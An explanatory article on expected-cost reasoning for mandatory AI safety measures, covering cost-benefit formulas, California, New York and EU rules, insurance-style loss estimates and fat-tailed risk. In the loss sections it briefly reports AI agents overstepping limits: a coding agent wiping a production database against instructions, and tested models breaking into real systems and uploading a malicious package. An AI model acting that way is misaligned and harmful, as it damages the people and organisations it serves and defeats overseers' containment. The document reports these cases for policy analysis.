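# Expected-cost arguments for mandatory AI safety measures

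## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The expected-cost argument for mandatory AI safety measures holds that the law should require AI developers to take a precaution when it costs less than the losses from accidents and catastrophes it would prevent on average. A safety measure here is anything that makes those losses rarer or smaller, such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, reporting incidents, or delaying a launch. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already made some of these measures compulsory. The argument offers a way to judge whether they were right to do so and whether they should require more.

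Expected cost is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% yearly chance of losing $100 has an expected cost of $1 a year, although the actual loss is nothing in most years and $100 in the others. For rare disasters, the gap between the average and any actual year is enormous. Asteroid impacts kill nobody in practically every year, but Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, put their expected toll at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest strikes.

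Regulatory cost-benefit analysis applies this kind of average to rules. An analyst compares the world with and without a rule, converts the differences into money as far as possible, and recommends the rule if the gains exceed the costs, regardless of who gains and who pays. *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Australian Productivity Commission's submission to a government consultation on compulsory safeguards, applies the method to AI. The Commission wrote that regulators should "weigh the expected harm" from a use of AI against the expected cost of regulating to reduce it, and should add new rules only where there is a net benefit. It also insisted that AI be compared with realistic alternatives, so a self-driving car should be judged against a competent human driver rather than a world without road deaths.

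The Commission went on to argue against a new economy-wide AI law. For general-purpose models, it preferred to wait and see which harms emerged, reasoning that rules against unknown harms would either miss them or cost too much. So the method doesn't inherently favour regulation. Someone who accepts the whole method can still disagree with the Commission about the numbers, by replying that waiting does little damage only if the first serious harm is small enough to recover from.

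### Where the argument comes from

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, gave the best-known general statement of this reasoning in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Posner examined four risks that could, at their worst, end advanced civilisation: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Posner argued that a simple cost-benefit framework could guide the response to all of them, even where analysts could put only wide bounds on the probabilities, and that it showed governments were doing too little. Posner also discussed superintelligent machines but set them aside, judging that they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat.

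Parson, who reviewed the book for economists, agreed that each of the four risks deserved more effort but thought the general framework had added little to Posner's case. Parson found that the persuasive parts rested on arguments particular to each risk, and that Posner had applied the common method thinly and unevenly. Impacts are the only one of Posner's four risks with an objectively measurable distribution of harm, because astronomers can count asteroids and date old craters. Parson's complaint is therefore serious for anyone who wants to apply the method to AI, which has no comparable record from which to estimate harm.

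The accelerator case shows how a small probability can produce a large expected loss. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, two groups of physicists used the survival of the Moon and other bodies under cosmic radiation to set an upper limit on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. One group's limit was 1 in 500 million a year, and the other's main figure was 1 in 500,000. Kent (2003) objected that such limits are not reassuring by themselves when expressed as expected values. With about six billion people alive, the first allows up to 12 expected deaths a year and the second up to 12,000. Kent's point about the limits holds even though most experts had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower.

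In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) applied this reasoning to the extreme case of human extinction. Matheny argued that preventing extinction can have a high expected value even if the probability of extinction is very low, because the loss would include all future human lives. Using asteroids as the example, Matheny concluded that spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on defence would be warranted even if humanity had only one generation left. That figure is based on the usual value of a statistical life (the dollar figure that analysts use for preventing one death) and appears in a passage quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020).

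The same multiplication can be described as calculating an insurance premium. Boslough (2019) cites a 2015 remark by Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, that a premium based on probability and consequences would justify spending $1 billion a year to reduce asteroid risk. For AI, the premium is the cost of the safety measure and the loss is the catastrophe.

### The test and a worked example

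A rule passes the expected-cost test if

p × r × L > C + D

where

- p is the baseline risk, the yearly probability of the loss if the government does not adopt the rule;
- r is the risk reduction, the share of that baseline risk which the rule removes (0 for a useless rule, 1 for a perfect one);
- L is the loss, the total harm of the event in money, including a value for deaths where the analyst counts them;
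- C is the compliance cost, what developers and regulators spend each year to carry out the rule;
- D is the delay cost, the yearly value of AI benefits that arrive later, or never, because of the rule.

Both sides are in dollars per year. The left side is the expected loss the rule prevents, and the right side is what society gives up to prevent it. If a rule guards against several kinds of loss, the analyst calculates p × r × L for each and adds the results.

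Some risk models split the probability further. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected harm from AI-assisted attacks as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm of a success. They then subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI. The product of the first two factors takes the place of p and is the expected number of successful attacks a year. The result of the subtraction is easy to confuse with r, but it measures the harm that AI adds, whereas r measures how much of the harm a particular rule removes, and a model could add a great deal of risk that the rule doesn't reduce.

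The benefit of the rule is the product of p, r and L, so errors in those estimates multiply. Suppose that accountants know C to within 10% and economists know L to within a factor of two, but experts' estimates of p range from 0.01% to 1% a year. The benefit is then uncertain by a factor of at least 100, and estimating C more precisely would not reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 trillion loss from 1% to 0.9%. The expected loss falls from $50 billion a year to $45 billion. The rule prevents $5 billion a year in expected loss for $2 billion, so it passes the expected-cost test. The figures are invented, and the example favours the rule by setting the delay cost at zero, although a measure that holds back a useful model for months has a real delay cost.

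If the yearly chance is 0.1% instead, the same rule prevents only $0.5 billion in expected losses a year, which is less than its $2 billion cost. The rule's expected benefit equals its cost at the break-even probability, (C + D) / (r × L). Here that is $2 billion divided by a tenth of $5 trillion, or 0.4% a year.

| Yearly chance without the rule (p) | Expected loss without the rule | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the rule | Net result |
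|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | gain of $3 billion |
| 0.4% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | break-even |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | loss of $1.5 billion |

In the bottom row, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, more than twice the cost of the rule, but the rule still costs more than it saves because it removes only a tenth of that loss. An advocate who multiplies a loss by its probability and compares the result with the cost of a safety rule has left out r, and has in effect assumed that the rule works perfectly. The top and bottom rows also show that probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a thousand lead to opposite verdicts, and few people could defend either figure over the other for an event that has never happened.

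Passing the expected-cost test shows that a measure is worth its cost to society as a whole. The argument for making the measure mandatory also depends on the premise that much of the loss would fall on people other than the developer, which economists call an externality.

### What "mandatory" means in practice

AI safety laws can range from requiring developers to publish what they do about risk to letting a government forbid a release. Current American laws are closer to the first kind. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the first of these laws, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 covers developers who train a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

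Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model). It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and every three months it must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

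Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework and is legally bound to follow it. The law sets no level of safety, so the risk reduction depends heavily on what the company chose to write. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. So r and C should include only the risk reduction and spending that the legal duty adds, and both may be small.

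The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording, but it requires more detail in the framework, allows only 72 hours for incident reports, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. It also charges large developers for the state's cost of running the scheme, so one part of C becomes a fee they pay. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that this law also requires an independent third party to audit each large developer's safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does.

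More demanding proposals have fared worse. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of nine frameworks, found that the modest bills, which mirror what companies already do, became law while the most demanding ones stalled. That may change, since Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That power could remove far more risk than a publishing duty, but it could also impose a delay cost, which a publishing duty hardly does.

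Europe already goes further than the American states. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

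The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code, requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and lets them go ahead with a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. No American state law contains this step. If the risks are not acceptable, developers must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. They must also secure the model against theft and report to the EU's AI Office before putting it on the market. The estimate can be a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, which amounts to p and L, or a single word such as "moderate". The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable by criteria it has written and justified, without comparing the expected loss with the cost of preventing it.

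California and New York define the relevant harm more narrowly. In both laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Neither law counts a fall in share value as property damage.

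The definition sets a minimum for L but no number for p, which need only be "foreseeable and material". The $5 trillion loss in the base example is 5,000 times the $1 billion minimum. Leaving deaths and injuries aside, a rule that cost $2 billion a year and removed a tenth of the risk would break even only if about twenty $1 billion incidents a year were expected without it. A reporting rule that removed as much risk for $10 million a year would break even at one such incident a decade.

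## Estimating what AI accidents cost

Analysts can estimate the loss, L, from a house fire or car crash by averaging thousands of past claims. AI accidents have so far been few and mostly small, so analysts have to base L on losses from other technologies or estimate the cost of a kind of accident that has never happened.

### Losses on record

Published loss figures usually cover particular firms or groups, and the loss to society can be larger or smaller. In 2012 a fault in the trading firm Knight Capital's automated order system cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Much of that money went to the traders on the other side, so society lost less than Knight did. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated the direct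 loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That figure leaves out losses to smaller businesses, foreign companies and stranded travellers, so society probably lost more. CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the loss from its error, whereas Knight bore the loss from its own.

Neither system was AI in today's sense, but an AI agent with access to live systems can fail in much the same way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding agent that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

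Cybercrime has a longer record, and estimates of its cost vary widely depending on what they include. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, but that total includes only what victims reported to one American agency. Anterola and colleagues prefer a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimate comes partly from scaling up British and American surveys of victims. It includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Both figures are yearly totals for a very large number of crimes, so neither can serve as L for a single accident.

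In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems while being tested on their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases involving Claude models. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

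As far as outsiders know, the damage was small, so these accidents are better evidence of how often containment fails than of how much a failure can cost. Suppose ten such intrusions happen in a year, each with some chance of disabling a system whose failure would cost $10 billion. The expected annual loss is $100 million if that chance is 1 in 1,000, and $10 billion if it is 1 in 10. Ten harmless intrusions would be unsurprising in either case, with a probability of 99% at the lower chance and 35% at the higher one. A much larger accident might also happen differently, for example through a model that hides what it is doing, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

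### Pricing an attack that has never happened

Insurers had a similar problem after the September 11 attacks, which cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. They had too few past attacks to predict the next one, and they began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the federal government pays part of the largest losses. The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes a yearly exercise, called a data call, that the government runs to find out how large those losses might be. Part of the exercise deals with hypothetical attacks.

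1. The Treasury writes a scenario that gives the place, the time and the extent of the damage. It writes a new one each year, as its notice in the Federal Register (2026) points out.
2. Each insurer works out which of its current policies would pay and how much. It divides the total between itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government.
3. A statistical company collects the answers, pools them or removes the insurers' names, and passes the results to the Treasury, which publishes the totals.

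Insurers have had to take part in the data call since 2017, unless they earn less than $10 million a year from the relevant kinds of policy. In 2026 the response rate, measured by premiums, was at least 99.7% among larger domestic insurers and at least 74.1% among small ones. Small insurers supply other data but don't have to price the scenario.

The 2026 scenario appears in the US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026). Terrorists seize a cargo jet full of fuel as it leaves Dulles airport, near Washington, and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion damages and shuts down everything within 500 metres, including eleven data centres. At the same time, malware they planted earlier disables a large cloud provider throughout the United States. A quarter of the provider's service returns after 18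 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all of it after a week. Insurers have to count property damage, workers' compensation and the income businesses lose while the cloud is down, and leave out lawsuits, fines and ransom payments.

The insurers' answers add up to about $14.6 billion, including about $12.9 billion for cyber losses. So the insurers expected to pay roughly eight times as much for a week of disruption as for the explosion.

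This total differs from the L of the expected-cost test. It leaves out the part of each loss that policyholders bear themselves, all losses to uninsured businesses, and the small insurers' share, and it includes only what workers' compensation would pay for a worker's death. These gaps make it too low. But the Treasury told each insurer to assume that the malware hit whichever cloud provider would cause that insurer the largest loss. Insurers with different customers may well have chosen different providers, so the total could be higher than what they would jointly pay if any one provider failed.

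Insurance may cover only a small part of a very large loss. The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) uses a commercial risk model to estimate the damage from attacks on the Indian Point nuclear plant north of New York City, treating the closed plant as if it were still operating. If armed attackers disabled the safety systems and released 15% to 20% of the plant's radioactive material, the damage to other people's property would be $240.8 billion. If an airliner hit a reactor but left its safety systems working, property damage would be $3.9 billion. The estimated loss therefore changes about sixtyfold depending on whether the safety systems keep working. Much of the larger loss would be uninsured, because many property policies exclude radioactive contamination and the nuclear industry's liability cover stops at about $16 billion. The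 $240.8 billion estimate is high but plausible, since the government of Belarus puts its own losses from the Chernobyl accident at $235 billion over thirty years.

### A data call for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed that the US government run the same kind of exercise for AI catastrophes. Researchers already hold war games about AI, but these seldom produce an estimate of the total loss, and insurers employ people who make such estimates. The government can also compel almost the whole market to take part. By one estimate, more than 700 insurers answered in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the scenario exercises that Lloyd's of London ran in 2023. Carpenter and co-authors think the scenarios would be useful even if the loss figures were poor, because writing out how a disaster unfolds shows where somebody could have stopped it.

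The exercise would be cheap. The terrorism program reportedly costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, not counting insurers' time. The US Treasury estimates that each larger insurer spends about 90 hours on its form. Even at several times the cost, an AI version would be worthwhile if it moderately improved one decision about a rule that costs billions.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI losses may not fit the format. The Ashburn attack is over in a week and the scenario covers only the American market, whereas an AI catastrophe could be global, and one failure could make others more likely. But they argue that an AI-assisted cyberattack or bioweapon would do the kinds of damage that insurers already have to consider. They also point out that terrorism, which people thought was uninsurable in 2001, now has a thriving insurance market.

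The reply about familiar kinds of damage is convincing for a single large cyberattack but less so for a cascade, because each insurer estimates its own payouts on the assumption that the rest of the economy, including its reinsurers, keeps functioning. The comparison with terrorism insurance is also less encouraging because that market recovered with federal backing. Even now, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay for the portion of annual losses above $100 billion.

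Carpenter and co-authors also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. The current data call can't do this because the Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost but not how likely it is.

Stix and colleagues tried to price larger AI disasters without relying on insurers. They searched 130 works for accounts of people losing control of AI systems, found 40 scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They used published estimates of the same or very similar disasters for half of these and made rough calculations for the rest. Their estimates range from $30 billion to about $550 trillion for human extinction. The selection affects these results because extinction, which is unusually easy to price, accounts for four of the twelve scenarios, while a gradual loss of human influence was too uncertain to include.

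The following table applies some of these figures to the rule in the base example, which costs $2 billion a year, removes a tenth of the risk and has no delay cost. The last column shows how often each event would have to occur for the rule to break even by guarding against that event alone.

| Event | Loss | What the figure counts | Break-even frequency without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the largest US companies | 3.7 times a year |
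| Ashburn attack | $14.6 billion | Insured losses under the US program | 1.4 times a year |
| Cheapest scenario in Stix and colleagues | $30 billion | Economic impact | Twice in three years |
| Sabotage at Indian Point | $240.8 billion | Damage to other people's property | Once in 12 years |
| Costliest scenario in Stix and colleagues | $550 trillion | Economic impact | Once in 27,500 years |

The rule would be very hard to defend as protection against outages. It could easily be worth its cost as protection against the event in the bottom row, but there is no record of such an event.

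### Combining observed and imagined events

A list of prices for single events is still not an expected yearly loss. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, show how to get from one to the other with a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. The total loss over a period of t years is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. The number is random, and so is each loss. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. For a single type of rare event, this is practically the same as p × L.

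The model sorts catastrophes into three classes: observed events, which have already happened; imagined events, which have not happened but which somebody has described in enough detail to price; and unimagined events, which nobody has thought of. When a team writes a new scenario, it moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one. Underwriters then estimate the event's cost and also its frequency, which the terrorism data call leaves out. An agency combines their estimates with the record of observed events, publishes the result and starts another round. Carpenter and co-authors want the scenario writers to be independent of the underwriters.

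An analyst who uses only the record divides the number of past events by the number of years to get λ, and averages their costs to get ξ. Anything that hasn't happened yet enters the estimate as zero. Compared with an estimate that includes imagined events, the resulting bias is

bias = Σ (π − 1) × λ × ξ

with one term for each imagined risk. Here π is the share of that risk which the analyst takes into account anyway, perhaps from reading the news. Since π is less than 1, every term is negative and the estimate comes out too low.

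Suppose, with invented figures, that AI accidents of familiar kinds cost $2 billion a year, and that each year there is a 1 in 50 chance of a cyberattack costing $100 billion and a 1 in 500 chance of a pandemic costing $5 trillion. The cyberattack adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss and the pandemic adds $10 billion, for a total of $14 billion. An analyst who ignores both will report $2 billion, a seventh of the total, and one who counts only a quarter of each will report $5 billion.

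Waiting for more data improves the estimate very slowly. With these probabilities, there is an 80% chance that neither disaster happens in a given decade, and the record then includes no losses from either. If the cyberattack does happen, it raises the ten-year average by $10 billion a year, which is five times the attack's expected annual cost. A short record will therefore usually give a figure that is much too low and occasionally one that is much too high. AI has had no catastrophe so far, so the main concern is that the figure is too low.

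The formula measures bias relative to the underwriters' estimates, so the result is a bias in the ordinary sense only if those estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues assume that mistakes in pricing imagined events average out to zero, so the mistakes make the final estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. But underwriters who never see how an imagined catastrophe turns out could easily all err in the same direction, especially if they read the same alarming scenario. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this possibility as "hyperanxiety".

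The basic model has two other limits that matter for AI. It assumes that one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of the next, which excludes the cascades that critics of an AI data call have in mind, though more complicated versions can relax this assumption. It also needs the average loss to be finite, which isn't guaranteed when losses have a fat tail. Events the team hasn't imagined still count as zero, however many rounds it completes.

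### Expected harm from misuse

To estimate the harm from criminals or terrorists using AI, analysts can start from the harm such people already do. Anterola and colleagues subtract this baseline from the harm they expect with AI. For cybercrime, they estimate both from scenarios that specify the attacker, target and method, such as a criminal group using ransomware against a medium-sized company. They divide the $500 billion in yearly harm from cybercrime among ten types of attack to get the harm without AI. Then they estimate how many more attacks AI would make possible and how much more often attacks would succeed.

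The last part of the estimate is a capability indicator, a test score that shows when a model has become good enough for the estimate to apply. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The first models to complete it were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in six of ten, both released in April 2026.

By their calculation, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were open to the public. To bring this below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. An estimate like this is much more useful to a regulator than a test score alone because it puts a dollar figure on the harm a model could do, given its capabilities and who can use it.

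The estimate is very uncertain. It is proportional to the $500 billion starting figure, and the confidence interval for that figure alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and co-authors acknowledge that they based most of the other inputs on their own judgement. They also warn that success in a simulated network does not directly measure success against real companies. Their firmer conclusion, which holds across the whole interval, is that publicly releasing such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in gross harm.

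They gave no figure for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin. We can still reason about how AI might change the risk. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the chances are 20% for working out a plan, 5% for making the agent and 10% for spreading it. The attack then succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If AI raises the first chance to 80%, the attack succeeds four times in 1,000. The risk has quadrupled, but the physical stages still stop nearly every attempt. Those stages offer less protection if attackers have several ways through one of them, such as synthesising a pathogen or taking one from a laboratory's collection, because only one way has to work.

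### Missing costs and harm that would have happened anyway

Indirect deaths are easy to miss. In the Indian Point model, the radiation release immediately kills 24 workers. According to the US Treasury, a Japanese government report attributed 2,313 premature deaths among people evacuated after the Fukushima nuclear accident to stress, lack of medical care and suicide, and none of those deaths to radiation. A large AI-caused blackout or hospital outage could kill people in similarly indirect ways, and an estimate built from insurance payments would barely include them. Estimates also tend to leave out slow harms. *Dark Speculation* deliberately excludes risks that build up gradually because its scenarios are about sudden catastrophes.

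The opposite mistake is to count harm that would have happened without AI, as someone would by using the $500 billion as the yearly loss from AI-assisted crime. Even the $67.9 billion is too high as a net figure, because Anterola and colleagues set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero. Nearly three-quarters of that figure comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented 75% of those losses, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If it prevented all of them, $18.25 billion would remain, mostly from more skilled attackers.

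The same subtraction applies to accidents. Suppose a hospital replaces an unreliable scheduling system with an AI agent that fails half as often. The hospital is better off, but the agent's failures will appear in a database of AI incidents, and their full cost will look like a loss caused by AI. To estimate what AI adds to accident losses, an analyst has to subtract the cost of the old system's failures, and there may be no record of those.

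## How rare extreme losses can dominate the total

The average loss from a catastrophe is easy to estimate when most losses are similar in size, but much harder when losses have a fat tail. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of a loss falls so slowly as its size increases that a few very large losses can make up most of the total.

### The Pareto distribution

The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Suppose that every AI catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, and let Z be the loss in billions of dollars. The chance that a loss exceeds some amount z is then

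P(Z > z) = z^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. When α is greater than 1, the average loss, and the share of that average which comes from losses above z, are

mean = α / (α − 1)

share above z = z^(1 − α)

With an exponent of 2, the mean is $2 billion. One catastrophe in a million costs more than $1 trillion, and such events account for only 0.1% of the mean, so an analyst could safely ignore them. With an exponent of 1.1, the mean is $11 billion. About one catastrophe in 2,000 costs more than $1 trillion, and these account for half the mean.

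A short record would hardly distinguish the two cases. The median loss is $1.4 billion with the higher exponent and $1.9 billion with the lower one. Even with an exponent of 1.1, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 100 catastrophes exceeds $1 trillion. An analyst who averages those 100 losses would then miss the events that account for half the true mean.

At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Real losses can't be infinite, because there is only so much to lose, so the analyst has to choose a cap, H. If anything worse than the cap counts as a loss of H, the mean for an exponent below 1 is

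mean with cap = (H^(1 − α) − α) / (1 − α)

With an exponent of 0.8, a cap of $100 trillion gives a mean of about $46 billion, and a cap of $1,000 trillion gives about $75 billion. Using Stix and colleagues' $550 trillion figure for human extinction as the cap would give $66 billion. The average cost of a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on a guess about the cost of the worst possible one.

The last column of this table applies these averages to the rule in the base example, which breaks even when expected losses without the rule are $20 billion a year.

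| Tail exponent | Average loss | Chance that a catastrophe exceeds $1 trillion | Share of the average from those events | Catastrophes a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 0.8, capped at $100 trillion | $46 billion | 1 in 250 | 74% | 0.43 |
| 0.8, capped at $1,000 trillion | $75 billion | 1 in 250 | 84% | 0.27 |

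The table assumes that the rule makes catastrophes of every size 10% less frequent. If the rule prevented ordinary accidents but not trillion-dollar ones, it would lose half its benefit at an exponent of 1.1 and most of it at 0.8.

Nobody knows the exponent for AI losses, but hurricanes show that a thin-tailed cause can have fat-tailed effects. Conte and Kelly's *Understanding the Improbable* (2021) compares records for hurricane strength with records for damage. When Hurricane Patricia set the record for low central pressure in 2015, it beat the previous one by 1.1%. Damage varies far more. The second most destructive American hurricane since 1980 did 44% more damage than the third. A normal distribution fitted to the damage figures implies that 1% of storms would cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 did.

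When the tail is fat, past records are a poor guide to future ones. In a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the next loss to break the record will on average be α / (α − 1) times the old record. That is twice the old record when α is 2 and eleven times when α is 1.1. So the modest size of AI accidents so far is weak evidence about the size of the worst one to come.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

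The Pareto example assumes that the analyst knows the exponent. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman considered analysts who must learn from limited data how widely outcomes can vary. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected benefit of protecting the future can then be unlimited. The paper is about climate change, but Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of comparable dangers.

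The reasoning goes as follows.

1. Let C be future consumption after all damage, with present consumption set at 1, and let Y be its logarithm. A disaster is then a large negative value of Y.
2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman assumes that its value, the marginal utility, is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. In terms of Y, marginal utility is e^(−ηY), so it grows exponentially with the size of the disaster.
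3. If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the probability of a disaster falls faster than marginal utility rises. Expected marginal utility is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
4. In practice, the analyst doesn't know s. Weitzman's analyst begins with no preference for any particular scale and updates on a finite number of observations. Very large values of s never quite disappear, and averaging over them turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of the size of the disaster.
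5. An exponential always outgrows a power. Multiplying the two and adding up over worse and worse disasters gives an infinite total. More data makes the tail fall faster, but no finite amount of data makes it fall fast enough.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost all its present consumption to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman did not recommend this, and instead set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, based on what people would pay to survive. Let v measure how much a society values its own survival, so that it would give up a share v × q of its yearly consumption to remove a very small probability q of its end. Estimates of the value of a statistical life suggest that v is about 100 for an individual. Weitzman thought it was presumably much higher for civilisation.

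With this limit in place, every quantity is finite. If η is 2, the share of consumption that society would pay to remove a probability q of its end works out at

w = qv / (1 + qv)

For a probability of 0.5%, society would pay 33% of its consumption if v is 100, 83% if v is 1,000 and 98% if v is 10,000. Weitzman gives the middle figure and says that we can hope at best to estimate v to within a factor of about ten. So the limit makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends on v, which nobody can measure well.

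Weitzman thought the theorem mattered most where people had little data and no good theory of how bad things could get. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past impacts to estimate that a large strike is very unlikely, but human-caused climate change has no precedent. By this standard, AI is much more like climate change than like asteroids.

### Replies to the theorem

William Nordhaus, the economist who built the best-known model of climate costs, accepted that analysts should take extreme events seriously but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he used an asteroid example to show the problem with infinite marginal utility. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might end all consumption. Weitzman's original utility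 function implies that society should spend the money even if the chance of an impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. No real society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

The survival limit largely resolves this objection. If v is 1,000 and η is 2, giving up a tenth of consumption is worthwhile only if the probability of the end exceeds about 1 in 9,000. At a probability of one in a billion, society would give up about a millionth of its consumption.

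Nordhaus also distinguished between weak and strong "tail dominance", using building codes as an example. Suppose planners decide how far to build from a fault by considering only earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century. They then repeat the analysis with the thousand-year earthquake, the ten-thousand-year earthquake and so on. If the safe distance grows but eventually levels off, tail dominance is weak, and planners can still find the best policy by including rare enough earthquakes. If the distance keeps growing, tail dominance is strong and there is no best policy. In the Pareto example, tail dominance is weak when the exponent is 1.1 and strong when it is 0.8 and there is no cap.

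Nordhaus used falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how fat the tail of economic disasters is. The estimated tail exponent was 4.22 for all disasters and 2.36 for falls of more than 70%. When the ratio of output before a disaster to output after it has a Pareto tail, expected utility is unbounded only if the risk-aversion parameter η is at least one more than the tail exponent. With a representative exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considered higher than people's normal level of risk aversion.

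This evidence is less reassuring than it looks. For the largest falls, which matter most, the threshold for η is only about 3.4. That is within the range of economists' estimates, 1.5 to 4, that Pindyck (2010) reports in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. These disasters also hit single countries, most of which could still trade with the rest of the world or get help from it, whereas a global catastrophe would leave nobody outside to help.

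A stronger objection is that Weitzman's theorem concerns the total expected loss, not the part that a particular measure would prevent. If the worst outcomes dominate the total but the measure can't affect them, they are irrelevant to the decision. For instance, the expected cost of human extinction is a reason to pass an incident-reporting law only if reporting makes extinction less likely.

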